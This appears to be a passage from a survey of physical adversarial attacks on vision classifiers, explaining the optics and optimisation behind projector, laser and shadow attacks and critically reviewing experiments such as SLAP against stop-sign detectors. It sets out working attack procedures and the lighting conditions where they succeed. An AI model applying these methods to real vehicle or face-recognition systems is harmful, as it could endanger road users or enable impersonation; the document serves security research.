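The attack starts with the projector shining a uniform light $\mathbf{f}_0$ on the object, which most classifiers tolerate. The camera records a clean image $\mathbf{g}_0=\mathbf{V}\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{f}_0)+\mathbf{b}$. The attacker then looks for a pattern $\boldsymbol\delta$ to add to the projector's input:

$$\begin{aligned}\boldsymbol\delta^*=\arg\max_{\boldsymbol\delta}\;&\mathcal{L}\big(\mathbf{V}\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{f}_0+\boldsymbol\delta)+\mathbf{b},\;\ell_{\text{target}}\big)\\ \text{subject to}\;&\lVert\mathbf{V}\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{f}_0+\boldsymbol\delta)-\mathbf{V}\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{f}_0)\rVert<\alpha,\\ &0\le\mathbf{f}_0+\boldsymbol\delta\le1\end{aligned}$$

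Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that rises as the classifier's output moves closer to the attacker's label $\ell_{\text{target}}$. The first constraint keeps the change in the camera image below a chosen size $\alpha$. The second keeps the input within the range the projector accepts.

This is awkward to solve because the unknown pattern sits inside $\mathcal{M}$. Gnanasambandam and colleagues therefore search for the change in the recorded image, $\boldsymbol\eta=\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{g}_0$, and require it to belong to the feasible set, which contains every image change that the projector can produce on that surface:

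$$\Omega=\{\boldsymbol\eta\mid\boldsymbol\eta=\mathbf{V}\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{f}_0+\boldsymbol\delta)-\mathbf{V}\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{f}_0),\;\;0\le\mathbf{f}_0+\boldsymbol\delta\le1\}$$

They can now use any standard digital attack to propose an image change. The proposal may fall outside $\Omega$, so after each step they bring it back:

$$\text{Project}_\Omega(\boldsymbol\eta)=\mathcal{T}\Big(\big[\mathcal{T}^{-1}(\mathbf{g}_0+\boldsymbol\eta)\big]_{[0,1]}\Big)-\mathbf{g}_0$$

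$\mathcal{T}$ is the complete model from projector input to camera image. The program runs $\mathcal{T}$ backwards to find the input that would produce the proposed image, clips that input to the range from 0 to 1, and runs $\mathcal{T}$ forwards to compute what the camera would record. The result is always achievable, but where colours mix strongly, it may not be the achievable colour closest to the proposed one.

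For a single pixel, the allowed inputs form a cube with red, green and blue along its edges. $\mathcal{M}$ stretches the scale along each edge, and $V$ then squashes and tilts the cube into a slanted box. Suppose a grey fabric's matrix has 0.6 for each colour on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while a red surface's matrix has 0.6 for red and 0.05 for green and blue. The fabric's box has 144 times the volume of the red surface's box, which is long and thin. On the red surface, the attacker can make the pixel a brighter or darker red but can hardly move it towards green or blue. Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch can be black or white, whereas most projections onto a stop sign come out reddish.

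The two groups seem to disagree about reflective objects. Gnanasambandam and colleagues list them, with an apple as an example, among the hard cases. Lovisotto and colleagues call traffic signs easier targets because they are so reflective. The two groups may just mean different things by "reflective". A glossy apple behaves partly like a mirror and sends much of the beam away from the camera, which makes $V$ small. Road signs usually have a coating that returns light towards its source, so a camera near the line of the beam would receive plenty of it.

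### One pixel in dim and bright light

The effect of the surroundings is easier to see with one colour of one pixel. Suppose the projector's response is $\mathcal{M}(f)=f^{2.2}$ and the uniform light has an input of 140/255. Gnanasambandam and colleagues used that input level on a real stop sign, but the other numbers in this example are invented. At that input the projector emits 0.267 of its full brightness. Its output can fall to 0 or rise to 1, so it can change by between −0.267 and +0.733. Multiplying that change by $V$ gives the change in the recorded pixel.

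| | Rough fabric, dim room | Sunlit sign |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| $b$ | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Reading under uniform projector light | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Lowest and highest possible readings | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Possible change | −0.16 to +0.44 | −0.013 to +0.037 |

If the attack algorithm proposes a change of −0.25 on the fabric, the pixel would have to drop to 0.11. Ambient light alone gives 0.20, and the projector cannot remove light, so the correction step sets the projector input to zero and the change becomes −0.16. A proposed change of +0.10 is achievable with an input of about 0.68.

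The attacker can darken the pixel only because the uniform light was already on, and can never take it below $b$. The same limit applies in *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020), which aims a projector at the camera's lens instead of at the object. Its optimisation therefore penalises negative values more heavily than positive ones.

The formula for $\Omega$ doesn't include $\mathbf{b}$, because it is present in both images and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Sunlight still weakens the projector's effect, because the camera reduces its exposure in bright conditions and then records less of the projector's light, so $V$ shrinks. On a grey surface the exposure scales $V$ and $b$ equally, so $b/V$ is the ambient light divided by the projector's full light. That ratio is 15 for the sunlit sign and one third for the fabric. If the camera doesn't reduce its exposure, bright pixels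 reach the sensor's maximum and extra light no longer registers.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues treat $\mathbf{V}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ as fixed during an attack. Man and colleagues include automatic exposure in their model, as a factor that multiplies the whole image:

$$\gamma=\frac{I_{\text{env}}}{I+I_{\text{env}}}$$

$I$ is the light that reaches the camera from the projector, and $I_{\text{env}}$ is the ambient light. When the two are equal, the camera records the parts of the scene that the projector doesn't light at half their earlier brightness. An attacker can therefore darken those parts, but only all by the same proportion.

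### From one pixel to a label

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses between two labels based on whether the total is positive or negative. Gnanasambandam and colleagues analyzed this kind of classifier because its boundary between labels is flat.

Suppose it has 1,000 pixel values and every weight has a size of 0.01, with half of them negative. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens the 500 pixels with positive weights and brightens the other 500:

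$$\text{Fabric:}\quad 500\times0.01\times0.16+500\times0.01\times0.44=3.0$$

$$\text{Sunlit sign:}\quad 500\times0.01\times0.013+500\times0.01\times0.037=0.25$$

If the clean image has a score of 1, the attacker can change the label on the fabric but not on the sunlit sign.

These totals assume that the attacker can use the projector's full range. Gnanasambandam and colleagues avoid both ends because a small change in the input produces a large change in light near the top, and the backward calculation becomes unstable near the bottom. If inputs were limited to values between 0.2 and 0.85, the score could move by about 2.0 on the fabric and 0.17 on the sign.

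The result for the sunlit sign depends heavily on the choice of 1,000 pixels. With 100,000 values and the same weights, the sign's score could move by 25, and many classifiers take more than 100,000 input values. A change of 0.013 is about three brightness levels out of 255, which can be enough to fool a network when the attacker edits the image file directly. The size of the feasible set therefore doesn't prove that projection fails in sunlight.

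Blur and noise are a large part of why such small changes fail in practice. To cope with blur, Gnanasambandam and colleagues often applied the same update to every pixel in an eight-by-eight block, which leaves the attacker with a sixty-fourth as many independent choices. In the linear example, if a block has as many positive weights as negative ones, changing all its pixels by the same amount doesn't change the score. The fine four-pixel pattern failed for the same reason when the camera moved back.

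### A projector against daylight

Illuminance is the amount of light falling on a surface, measured in lux (lumens per square metre). Gnanasambandam and colleagues used a projector rated at 3,600 lumens. If all of that light fell evenly on one square metre, the illuminance would be 3,600 lux.

A sign stands upright, so the daylight that matters is the light falling on a vertical surface. *Improving filter recommendations*, a study of electronically tinted glasses, measures this with a sensor on the front of the frame. *Ambient light level varies with different locations and environmental conditions* gives a median for cloudy weather across several outdoor places. Some of these were under porches or trees, so a sign in the open would usually get more light than this median.

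Street lighting is far weaker. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Illuminance and Luminance Design Values for Continuous Lighting* lists averages of 0.4 to 1.6 foot-candles for ordinary roads. The department's *Illumination for Intersections* gives a range of 1.8 to 3.4 foot-candles where two major roads meet. One foot-candle is 10.76 lux (Gibbons, McLean and colleagues, 2023, *FHWA Lighting Handbook*).

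| Condition | Ambient light (lux) | 3,600 lux as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the sun, median | 47,700 | 0.08 |
| Back to the sun, median | 10,700 | 0.34 |
| Cloudy day, median of outdoor places | 800 | 4.5 |
| Shade, median | 370 | 9.7 |
| Lit junction of major roads | 19–37 | about 100–190 |
| Lit road | 4–17 | about 210–840 |

On a sunny day, the light falling on a sign varies by a factor of more than four with the direction it faces, so a sign that is too brightly lit to attack in the morning may be somewhat more vulnerable in the afternoon. The street-lighting values are for light on the pavement. An upright sign would receive a different amount, and headlamps would add to it, but the projector's advantage at night is so large that neither is likely to matter much.

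In practice, an attacker is likely to get less than 3,600 lux. Lovisotto and colleagues measured about 2,200 lumens from a projector rated at up to 4,000, and only about 800 lux reached their sign because much of the beam missed it. Direct sun is 60 times as strong as that. The projector's light also spreads out, so doubling the distance with the same lens cuts the illuminance to a quarter. The team concluded from its experiments that the attack is practical only up to roughly 400 lux of ambient light, which they say is about the level at sunrise or sunset on a clear day.

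Their optimisation results also help to explain the failure in brighter light. They fitted a new colour model and computed a new pattern at each of five light levels. For the German sign classifier from Eykholt and colleagues' study, the optimiser reduced its loss to 0.01 at 120 lux, but only to 9.12 at 600 lux. A shrinking feasible set explains this well. The colour model's error fell from 0.020 to 0.011 over the same range, so poor calibration doesn't explain the higher loss, although colours are easier to predict when the projector barely changes them.

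Ambient light is also a problem for projectors outside security research. Akiyama, in *Increasing Controllability of Color in Projection-Based Appearance Control*, names it as one of the main reasons why almost none of the many systems for recolouring real objects have reached practical use, and most of the studies assumed a dark room.

### Paint in the same light

A white sticker that reflects 80 per cent of the light falling on it is 16 times as bright as a black one that reflects 5 per cent. This ratio is the same at noon and at dusk because the sun lights the attacker's pattern along with everything else.

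Projected light has to compete with the sun. On a plain surface with ambient light $A$ and projector light $P$, the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts of a pattern is at most

$$\frac{A+P}{A}=1+\frac{P}{A}$$

With 3,600 lux from the projector, this ratio is 1.08 on a surface facing the sun and 10.7 in the shade. It reaches 16, the figure for stickers, only when the ambient light falls to 240 lux. Black paint can also make a white surface much darker, which a projector can do only indirectly, through the camera's exposure. After dark the projector has the advantage because it supplies its own light, while paint is visible only under street lamps or headlamps.

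### Why people can usually see the pattern

The feasible set is also why Gnanasambandam and colleagues concluded that their attack cannot go unnoticed. In a digital attack, the smallest change that works depends only on how far the image is from the boundary between two labels. A projected change must cross that boundary and also belong to the feasible set, so the smallest one that works is at least as large as the digital one, and often larger. Blur from the projector's optics can increase it further.

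In the linear classifier, for example, changing every pixel by 0.10 in the right direction moves the score by exactly 1, and the attacker can make that change with the fabric. With a projector at $V=0.25$, the attacker can darken a pixel by only 0.067, so the brightened pixels have to change by 0.133 to compensate. At $V=0.2$, the attack works only if the projector is fully on or fully off at every pixel, which is the most conspicuous pattern it can produce. Below $V=0.2$, no pattern works, however visible it is.

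This argument sets a minimum size for the change, but it doesn't prove that people will always see a change of that size. On a surface like the fabric, the projected minimum is the same as the digital one. The researchers report small average differences for individual attacks, between 2.1 and 6.9 brightness levels out of 255. They still describe the patterns on a book as visible, and an average over the whole image can hide much larger changes in a few places.

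A stronger reason to expect people to notice is that the limit $\alpha$ compares two pictures both taken with the projector on, while a passer-by would compare the lit sign with an ordinary one. In the fabric example, the uniform light raises the reading from 0.20 to 0.36 before the attacker adds any pattern, a rise larger than the 0.10 needed to change the label. The passer-by might also see the beam or the projector.

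### A fixed camera and a still scene

Gnanasambandam and colleagues claim that their theory shows exactly which objects an attacker can and cannot attack, but this holds only for a linear classifier with known weights and an object they have calibrated. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so an attack may cause a wrong label even when the feasible set is small, or fail to produce the label the attacker wants even when it is large. The theory fits their finding that the cardigan was easy to attack and the mug hard, but they used it to explain those results afterwards. A stricter test would be to calculate a new object's feasible set and predict the outcome before trying the attack.

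The equations also apply only to one camera in one position. $V^{(x)}$ and $b^{(x)}$ belong to a pixel of the camera image, and if the camera moves, that pixel records a different point on the object. Camera settings matter too. One pattern, computed for a stop sign at a sensitivity of ISO 800, kept working from ISO 200 to 1,600. It failed at ISO 3,200 because many pixels had reached their maximum value, as expected from the model.

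The scene also has to stay the same. A cloud that moves off the sun changes $\mathbf{b}$ and, through the exposure, $\mathbf{V}$. The model also assumes that each picture captures a single moment under steady light, which is not quite right for sensors that read an image row by row.

Lovisotto and colleagues deal with part of the viewpoint problem by averaging over simulated distances and angles, as sticker designers do. A pattern projected onto a flat sign stays fixed to its surface, so the pattern and the sign appear to change shape together as the camera moves. However, they calibrate the colours from a single position and use that colour model for every simulated view. This is reasonable for a matt surface but less so for a shiny one, where the amount of projector light that reaches the camera can change sharply with the angle.

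## Experiments with projectors

An attacker who can see the classifier's output can project a pattern, photograph the result and try again, without needing equations for the projected light. The earliest experiment described here worked this way. Later researchers modelled the projector and camera so that they could compute a pattern in software and project only the finished version.

### Trial and error with a live camera

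Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, pointed a projector and a webcam at small targets in an office. Their pattern was a 32-by-32 grid, black except for one coloured square. An attacker therefore had only five numbers to choose, two for the square's position and three for its colour. They searched for good values with differential evolution, which needs nothing from the classifier except its output:

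1. The program creates a set of candidate squares.
2. The projector shows each candidate, the webcam photographs the scene, and the classifier returns the probability of the correct label.
3. The program keeps the candidates that lower this probability most and varies them to make new ones.
4. It repeats the cycle with the new set.

The classifier was a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. On a printed photograph of a horse, the search reduced the probability of "horse" from 98 to 22 per cent. On a toy car, it reduced "automobile" from 89 to 43 per cent, and "truck" became the most probable label.

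A second round of tests makes these results less impressive. Nichols and Jasper used ten figurines, one for each class, and changed the background of the pattern from black to white. They also added two simpler conditions for comparison, plain white light and a square in a random position. The probability of the correct label stayed at about 100 per cent for the car, bird, horse and ship whatever the projector showed. The table gives the average probability for the other six.

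| Figurine | Room light only | Plain white light | Random square | Evolved square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 100% | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| Cat | 99% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Deer | 100% | 52% | 55% | 47% |
| Dog | 99% | 51% | 48% | 39% |
| Frog | 89% | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Truck | 100% | 83% | 82% | 83% |

Differential evolution gave the lowest average score only for the deer and the dog. The comparison slightly disadvantages the method, because its averages cover all 200 images from the search, including the early failures. Still, plain white light caused most of the drop in score. Before each test, the researchers had also moved the figurine to wherever it scored highest under room light, so almost any later change to the scene was likely to lower the score. The experiment is good evidence that this classifier was fragile under new lighting, but it gives little reason to think the search had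 found unusually effective images.

### Six calibration photographs

Gnanasambandam and colleagues addressed the white-light problem by using uniform projector light as the baseline. They counted an attack as successful only if the pattern changed a label that was correct under the uniform light. They took six calibration photographs, ran the attack in software and projected the result once.

For the main experiment they attacked four real objects with two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They tried to turn each object into a poncho, a ball of wool, a buckler (a small shield) and a whiskey jug. They also tried two ways of limiting the perturbation, one based on its total size and the other on the largest change to any pixel value. This gave 16 attempts per object, of which the following succeeded:

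| Target label | Cardigan | Basketball | Mug | Teddy bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poncho | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wool | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Buckler | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Whiskey jug | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Of the 64 attempts, 31 succeeded. The choice of network made little difference (17 of 32 succeeded for VGG-16 and 14 of 32 for ResNet-50), and the choice of limit made almost none. Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute the differences between objects to optics, which fits the fact that every attempt on the cardigan succeeded. But an object's optics don't change with the target label, and all three successes on the teddy bear were for "wool", while three of the four on the mug were for "whiskey jug". An attacker apparently does best on difficult objects with a label for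 something that resembles the object.

The researchers also tested whether calibrating every pixel separately was worth the effort. They compared their method with a simpler one, which applies one colour correction to the whole image, by using both to attack a book with 15 randomly chosen target labels. Their method succeeded for 10 labels, and the simpler one succeeded for only 3 of those 10. However, all the attempts used the same book, and a single correction should do badly on a multicoloured cover.

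Finally, they took the equipment outdoors and made a classifier label a metal stop sign "speed limit 30". In a separate test of viewpoint, they computed a pattern for "speed limit 60", then moved the camera by 30 degrees and changed its zoom. The attack still worked after the move and some zooming, but failed once the sign became small in the image. They had computed this pattern pixel by pixel, without the larger blocks they used on household objects, so its fine detail would have blurred sooner as the sign shrank. The attack also worked despite most changes in camera sensitivity. These demonstrations used only a few photographs, so they don't give a success rate for a moving camera.

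### A pattern for changing distances and angles

Lovisotto and colleagues designed SLAP for a moving camera from the start. They wanted a car to miss a stop sign, so they counted any failure to detect it as success. This is easier than making a classifier output "speed limit 30".

To collect data for their colour model, they filmed the sign under each of the 27 projected colours. The camera took several frames to adjust to each colour, so they left gaps with no projection, and they took the median of ten frames to remove sensor noise. Filming took less than two minutes. They used a webcam for this step and a phone for the later tests, so the attack did not depend on calibrating the target camera.

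They then optimised the projected picture:

$$\arg\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,m}\,J\big(f(t+m\cdot P(x,w))\big)+\lambda\lVert P(x,w)-x\rVert_p+\mathrm{TV}(w)$$

$w$ is the picture sent to the projector, $x$ is the sign without the projection, and $P(x,w)$ is the colour model's prediction of how the lit sign will look. After $m$ resizes, rotates and tilts the predicted sign, the program places it on a road background $t$. $J$ measures how strongly the network $f$ detects a stop sign. For a detector, $J$ is the sum of the stop-sign probabilities over all the boxes, and for a classifier it is the probability of "stop". The second term limits the change to the sign. The third, total variation, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring parts of the picture, which a camera would blur.

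The expectation over $t$ and $m$ is the averaging that sticker designers use. The simulated signs were 25 to 90 pixels in size and tilted by up to 30 degrees. The projected picture had only 25 by 25 cells, so even at the smallest size each cell covered about one pixel. A pattern this coarse should survive distance much better than one computed pixel by pixel.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and the American and German sign classifiers from Eykholt and colleagues' sticker study. They put a real stop sign in a lecture theatre with the projector two metres away, then filmed the lit sign from 1 to 12 metres and at angles of up to 30 degrees. For each light level, they fitted a new colour model and computed new patterns. The table shows the share of frames in which the network found no stop sign. The researchers had full access to each network and designed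 the patterns for it.

| Ambient light (lux) | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | German classifier | American classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 180 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 440 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 99%" applies to the dimmest lighting tested, whereas ordinary office lighting is about 500 lux. Its comparison of defences gives somewhat different rates for the two sign classifiers, such as 69% for the American one at 600 lux. Mask R-CNN was the hardest to fool. It sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, which a projector doesn't alter when it only recolours the sign's face.

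Some of the failures in brighter light may have little to do with the patterns. At 440 lux, the German classifier missed the sign in 43.7 per cent of frames under its own pattern, 40.3 per cent under the pattern for YOLOv3 and 41.1 per cent under the one for Mask R-CNN. At 120 lux, where the projector had far more influence, the patterns for those two detectors had no effect on the classifier. Patterns are unlikely to transfer better as they get fainter, so the classifier probably struggled at 440 lux for another reason, perhaps glare from the floodlight that the researchers used to brighten the sign. They published results for a sign with no projected pattern only at 180 lux, so readers cannot tell how many of the errors at 440 lux would have happened anyway.

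Between the two detectors, the attacks transferred best in dim light. At 120 lux, the Mask R-CNN pattern hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7 per cent of frames, and the YOLOv3 pattern hid it from Mask R-CNN in 73.4 per cent. Both patterns also succeeded in every sampled frame against Google's commercial Vision service, whose internals the researchers could not see. They gave Google only frames taken within 6 metres, because the service missed most of the more distant signs even without an attack. At 600 lux, the Mask R-CNN pattern hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 0.4 per cent of frames and from Google's service in 16.7 per cent, though the service would probably have missed the sign in many of those frames without the pattern.

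### The driving test

For the outdoor test, Lovisotto and colleagues put the sign on a private road, with the projector about two metres in front of it. They drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour shortly before sunset, when about 120 lux of ambient light reached it. They reused the patterns from the lecture theatre without recalibrating. The attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time against both sign classifiers and more than 77 per cent of the time against both detectors.

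An attacker could therefore compute patterns in advance, at least for light levels close to those they had prepared for. Low-beam headlights made little difference, although the researchers expect high beams to weaken the attack. The driving tests used only one light level, the most favourable to the attack of the five tested indoors. The only evidence about daylight comes from the indoor tests, which went up to 600 lux, much dimmer than a typical cloudy day.

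The drive also covered only a short stretch of road. The phone recorded the sign from 18 metres away until it left the picture at about 7 metres, which takes roughly three or four seconds at those speeds. A car travelling at 15 kilometres an hour can still stop within the unrecorded 7 metres, and the indoor attacks on Mask R-CNN had been least successful at close range. A person also located the sign for the sign classifiers by drawing the first box around it, and a tracking program followed it from there.

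### Learning the whole projection process

In *SPAA* (2020), Huang and Ling focused on making the pattern harder to see. They replaced the optical equations with a neural network that predicts the camera's photograph from the picture sent to the projector. One part of the network learns where each projector pixel lands in the photograph, and the other learns how the light changes the colours. The network also receives a map of the areas the projector can reach, so that the attack doesn't rely on projecting light into shadows.

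They trained a new network for each scene on 500 pairs of projected pictures and photographs. The photography took three minutes and the training about six and a half. A program can trace backwards through the network to calculate how each projector pixel should change to alter the classifier's output.

The attack begins with a plain grey projection and takes 50 steps. At each step, the program checks the predicted photograph. If the probability of the target label is below 90 per cent, or the change to the image is smaller than a chosen minimum, it adjusts the pattern to fool the classifier more strongly. Otherwise, it makes the pattern fainter. The minimum is needed because the predicted photographs are imperfect, and a pattern that only just works in simulation will often fail when projected.

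Huang and Ling tested 13 scenes with real objects about 1.5 metres from the camera and projector. They tried ten target labels for each scene, so each cell in the table covers 130 targeted attempts. The last column gives the average colour difference on CIEDE2000, a scale based on human colour perception.

| Minimum change | Inception v3 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
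| 5 | 41.5% | 73.1% | 69.2% | 2.6–2.8 |
| 7 | 67.7% | 92.3% | 83.1% | 3.1–3.4 |
| 9 | 76.2% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 3.8–4.2 |
| 11 | 76.9% | 97.7% | 94.6% | 4.4–4.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the first increases in the minimum. Raising it from 5 to 7 adds 26 percentage points on Inception v3, while raising it from 9 to 11 adds less than one and still makes the pattern more visible. Untargeted attacks were much easier and failed only twice even at the lowest setting, both times on Inception v3.

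The word "stealthy" overstates how well these patterns are hidden. People can generally notice a colour difference of about 1 between two patches side by side, and every average in the table is well above that. A faint pattern is harder to spot on a cluttered object, so the projections may often go unnoticed, but confirming this would require tests on people as well as image measurements. The comparison also starts with the projector already on, as it did for Gnanasambandam and colleagues.

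Huang and Ling compared their method with a two-step alternative, which first attacks the photograph digitally and then looks for a projection that would reproduce the altered photograph. At a similar colour difference, the alternative succeeded in only 20 to 41 per cent of targeted attempts, depending on the classifier. The digital step produces changes that the projector cannot make, such as a pattern inside a bucket's shadow. Gnanasambandam and colleagues had met the same problem and solved it by adjusting each proposed change so that the projector could make it.

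They also tried the single-square search of Nichols and Jasper on these larger classifiers. The search never made a target label the top answer, even with the square enlarged to 41 by 41 pixels, and it caused a wrong label of any kind in at most 3 of the 13 scenes. This adds to the suspicion that the 2018 results depended on a weak classifier.

### Several classifiers and a camera that moves

SPAA computes a pattern for one classifier and one camera position. *CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried to relax both restrictions. It kept the network that predicts photographs, but optimised each pattern against three classifiers at once by adding up their errors.

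They dealt with camera movement indirectly. Because a pattern on the background may disappear behind the object or leave the picture when the camera moves, they calculated which parts of the image each classifier relied on most and concentrated the perturbation there, which mostly meant on the object itself. They still optimised the pattern for one camera position. Lovisotto and colleagues had simulated many positions, though a flat sign is much easier to simulate from new angles than a teddy bear.

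In an example from Li and colleagues, a pattern meant to turn a teddy bear into a "rooster" may produce "hen" once it is projected. To make this less likely, they also divided the classifier's scores by a number $T$, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Suppose "rooster" scores 5 and "hen" scores 3, with no other labels. The probability of "rooster" is 88 per cent at $T=1$ but only 73 per cent at $T=2$, and the gap between the scores would have to double to bring it back to 88 per cent. The higher temperature therefore pushes the optimiser towards a wider gap, which makes "rooster" more likely to remain the top label after projection.

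The tests covered ten objects from seven camera settings: the original position, four other angles up to 30 degrees away, and two changes of focal length. CAPAA's untargeted success rate averaged 82 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for SPAA. CAPAA still averaged 82 per cent without concentrating the pattern on important regions, so essentially all of the improvement came from optimising jointly against several classifiers. Concentrating the pattern made it fainter, reducing the colour difference from 4.7 to 3.8 at the strongest setting.

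Even the improvement over SPAA is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues say that attacking classifiers one at a time gives SPAA an advantage, but they seem to have tested each of its three single-classifier patterns on all three classifiers. If so, two thirds of SPAA's trials were transfer attacks, while CAPAA was optimised against every classifier it was tested on. Ten objects, seven camera settings and three classifiers would give 210 trials if each pattern were tested only on its own classifier, but one of SPAA's four published success rates, 68.73 per cent, doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 210. All four rates fit 630 trials, the total if every pattern were tested on every classifier.

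A fairer test involved four classifiers that neither method had used in its design. CAPAA succeeded in 29 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the classifier, and SPAA in 27 to 55 per cent. CAPAA was ahead on all four, but only by two to four percentage points. Most of its advantage seems to come from being designed with the same classifiers it is tested on.

Camera movement also remained a problem. In a smaller experiment with a teddy bear, Li and colleagues designed patterns against four classifiers, including a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Untargeted attempts succeeded 94 per cent of the time from the original camera position, but 49 per cent of the time when averaged over several positions. They acknowledge that their method depends on camera position, and suggest including several positions in the optimisation.

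### Projection onto faces

The simpler colour correction that failed on most of the book's labels came from an attack on faces. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues published a feasibility study in which they projected patterns onto a real face to fool a face-recognition system. Such a system typically converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares two photographs by the angle between their embeddings. If $u$ is the embedding of the attacker's lit face and $v$ that of the person they want to impersonate, the attack reduces the cosine distance

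$$1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The distance is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Gnanasambandam and colleagues kept this method's colour correction for their comparison but replaced its goal with a classification label. Their result of 3 out of 15 is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on a face, where the colours vary less than on a book cover.

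Shen and colleagues took a different approach to faces in 2019. Huang and Ling describe it as exploiting persistence of vision. When a projector alternates quickly between two patterns, people see a blend of the two, which can look close to plain light if the colours are suitable. A camera with a short enough exposure may record only one of the patterns. This could hide a pattern much better than making it fainter, but it depends on the camera's exposure as well as on the projector.

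Projection is easier to calibrate on a face than in road settings, because the attacker can stand still indoors, face the camera and choose their own position. However, staff at a checkpoint would likely notice a projector shining into someone's face.

### What the designs have in common

The five main experiments differ most in how much the attacker has to learn from the camera under attack.

| Experiment | Pictures from the attacked camera | Objects | Furthest from the laboratory |
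|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols and Jasper | 200 per figurine, during the search | Printed photograph, toys | Office |
| Gnanasambandam and colleagues | Six per scene | Household objects, real stop sign | Outdoor sign, a few photographs |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | None, as a separate camera supplied the data | Mainly a real stop sign | Private road, slow drive near sunset |
| Huang and Ling | More than 500 per scene | 13 scenes with solid objects | Indoor scenes |
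| Li and colleagues | A training set from one position | Ten solid objects | Indoor scenes |

SLAP has the most realistic design for a roadside attack because it does not need pictures from the passing car's camera, which an attacker would rarely have. It could work without them partly because its target was flat and had few colours. The other methods need six to several hundred photographs per scene, taken from the right position, and these are easy to get only if the attacker controls the camera or can put their own in its place.

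The success rates can't be used to rank the methods either. SPAA's targeted rates are mostly higher than the 48 per cent reported by Gnanasambandam and colleagues, but SPAA used far more calibration data, different objects and different limits on visibility, and neither team tested the other's method on its own scenes. SLAP's rates are for a different task, because they count frames in which a sign goes undetected.

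Lovisotto and colleagues were also the only group of the five to measure success at several levels of ambient light. Huang and Ling name sensitivity to ambient light as a limitation of their method but do not report success rates at different light levels. Their network learns each scene under fixed lighting, so a change in the weather or a lamp switched on nearby would probably require collecting the 500 pairs again.

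## Experiments with lasers, shadows, mirrors and infrared light

A projector can put a different colour on every part of an object, while a laser pointer draws only a line and a piece of cardboard casts only a shadow. These simpler attacks take much less preparation. Some also avoid the main weaknesses of projectors, because shadows and mirrors use sunlight instead of competing with it, and people cannot see infrared light. However, the attacker can rarely choose which wrong label the classifier gives.

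### Searching over a few numbers

Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laser Beam*, described a laser beam with five numbers:

$$\theta=[\lambda,\;r,\;b,\;w,\;\alpha]$$

The wavelength $\lambda$, from 380 to 750 nanometres, sets the beam's colour. The angle $r$ and the intercept $b$ set its position along the line $y=\tan(r)\,x+b$ in the picture. The other two parameters are the width $w$ and the brightness $\alpha$. To simulate a beam, a program adds the full colour to pixels within half a width of the line and a fading colour to pixels further out, up to five widths away.

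Sticker designers use the classifier's parameters to adjust thousands of values at once. With only five numbers, an attacker can try different settings and read the classifier's scores. Ten values for each number would still give 100,000 combinations, so Duan and colleagues used a greedy search:

1. The program starts with a random beam.
2. It picks one of the five numbers and changes it by a random step, up or down.
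3. It queries the classifier and keeps the change if the probability of the correct label has fallen.
4. It stops when the label changes. If it runs out of steps first, it starts again with a new random beam.

The restarts are needed because a greedy search can get stuck. Suppose the probability of "stop" is 60 per cent with the beam at 50 degrees, 70 per cent at 40 and 60 degrees, and 20 per cent at 120 degrees. A search that reaches 50 degrees will stay there, because a small step in either direction raises the probability, and only a new start nearer 120 degrees will find the better beam. In digital tests, increasing the number of starts from 1 to 200 raised the success rate from 72.8 to 95.1 per cent.

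An attacker can also use repeated queries to estimate how the score changes with each number. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried this for the corners of a triangular shadow in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, but the estimates kept exploding or vanishing. They think this happened because a shadow either covers a pixel or doesn't, so a small move of a corner may change nothing, while a slightly larger one changes several pixels at once.

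A single beam or shadow can change an image in far fewer ways than a projector can. These changes often include one that makes the classifier give a wrong label, but seldom one that produces a particular wrong label. Both research groups therefore counted any wrong label as a success.

### Laser beams

For the digital test, Duan and colleagues took 1,000 photographs that ResNet-50 labelled correctly. They came from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Simulated beams caused a wrong label for 95.1 per cent of them, after an average of 834 queries.

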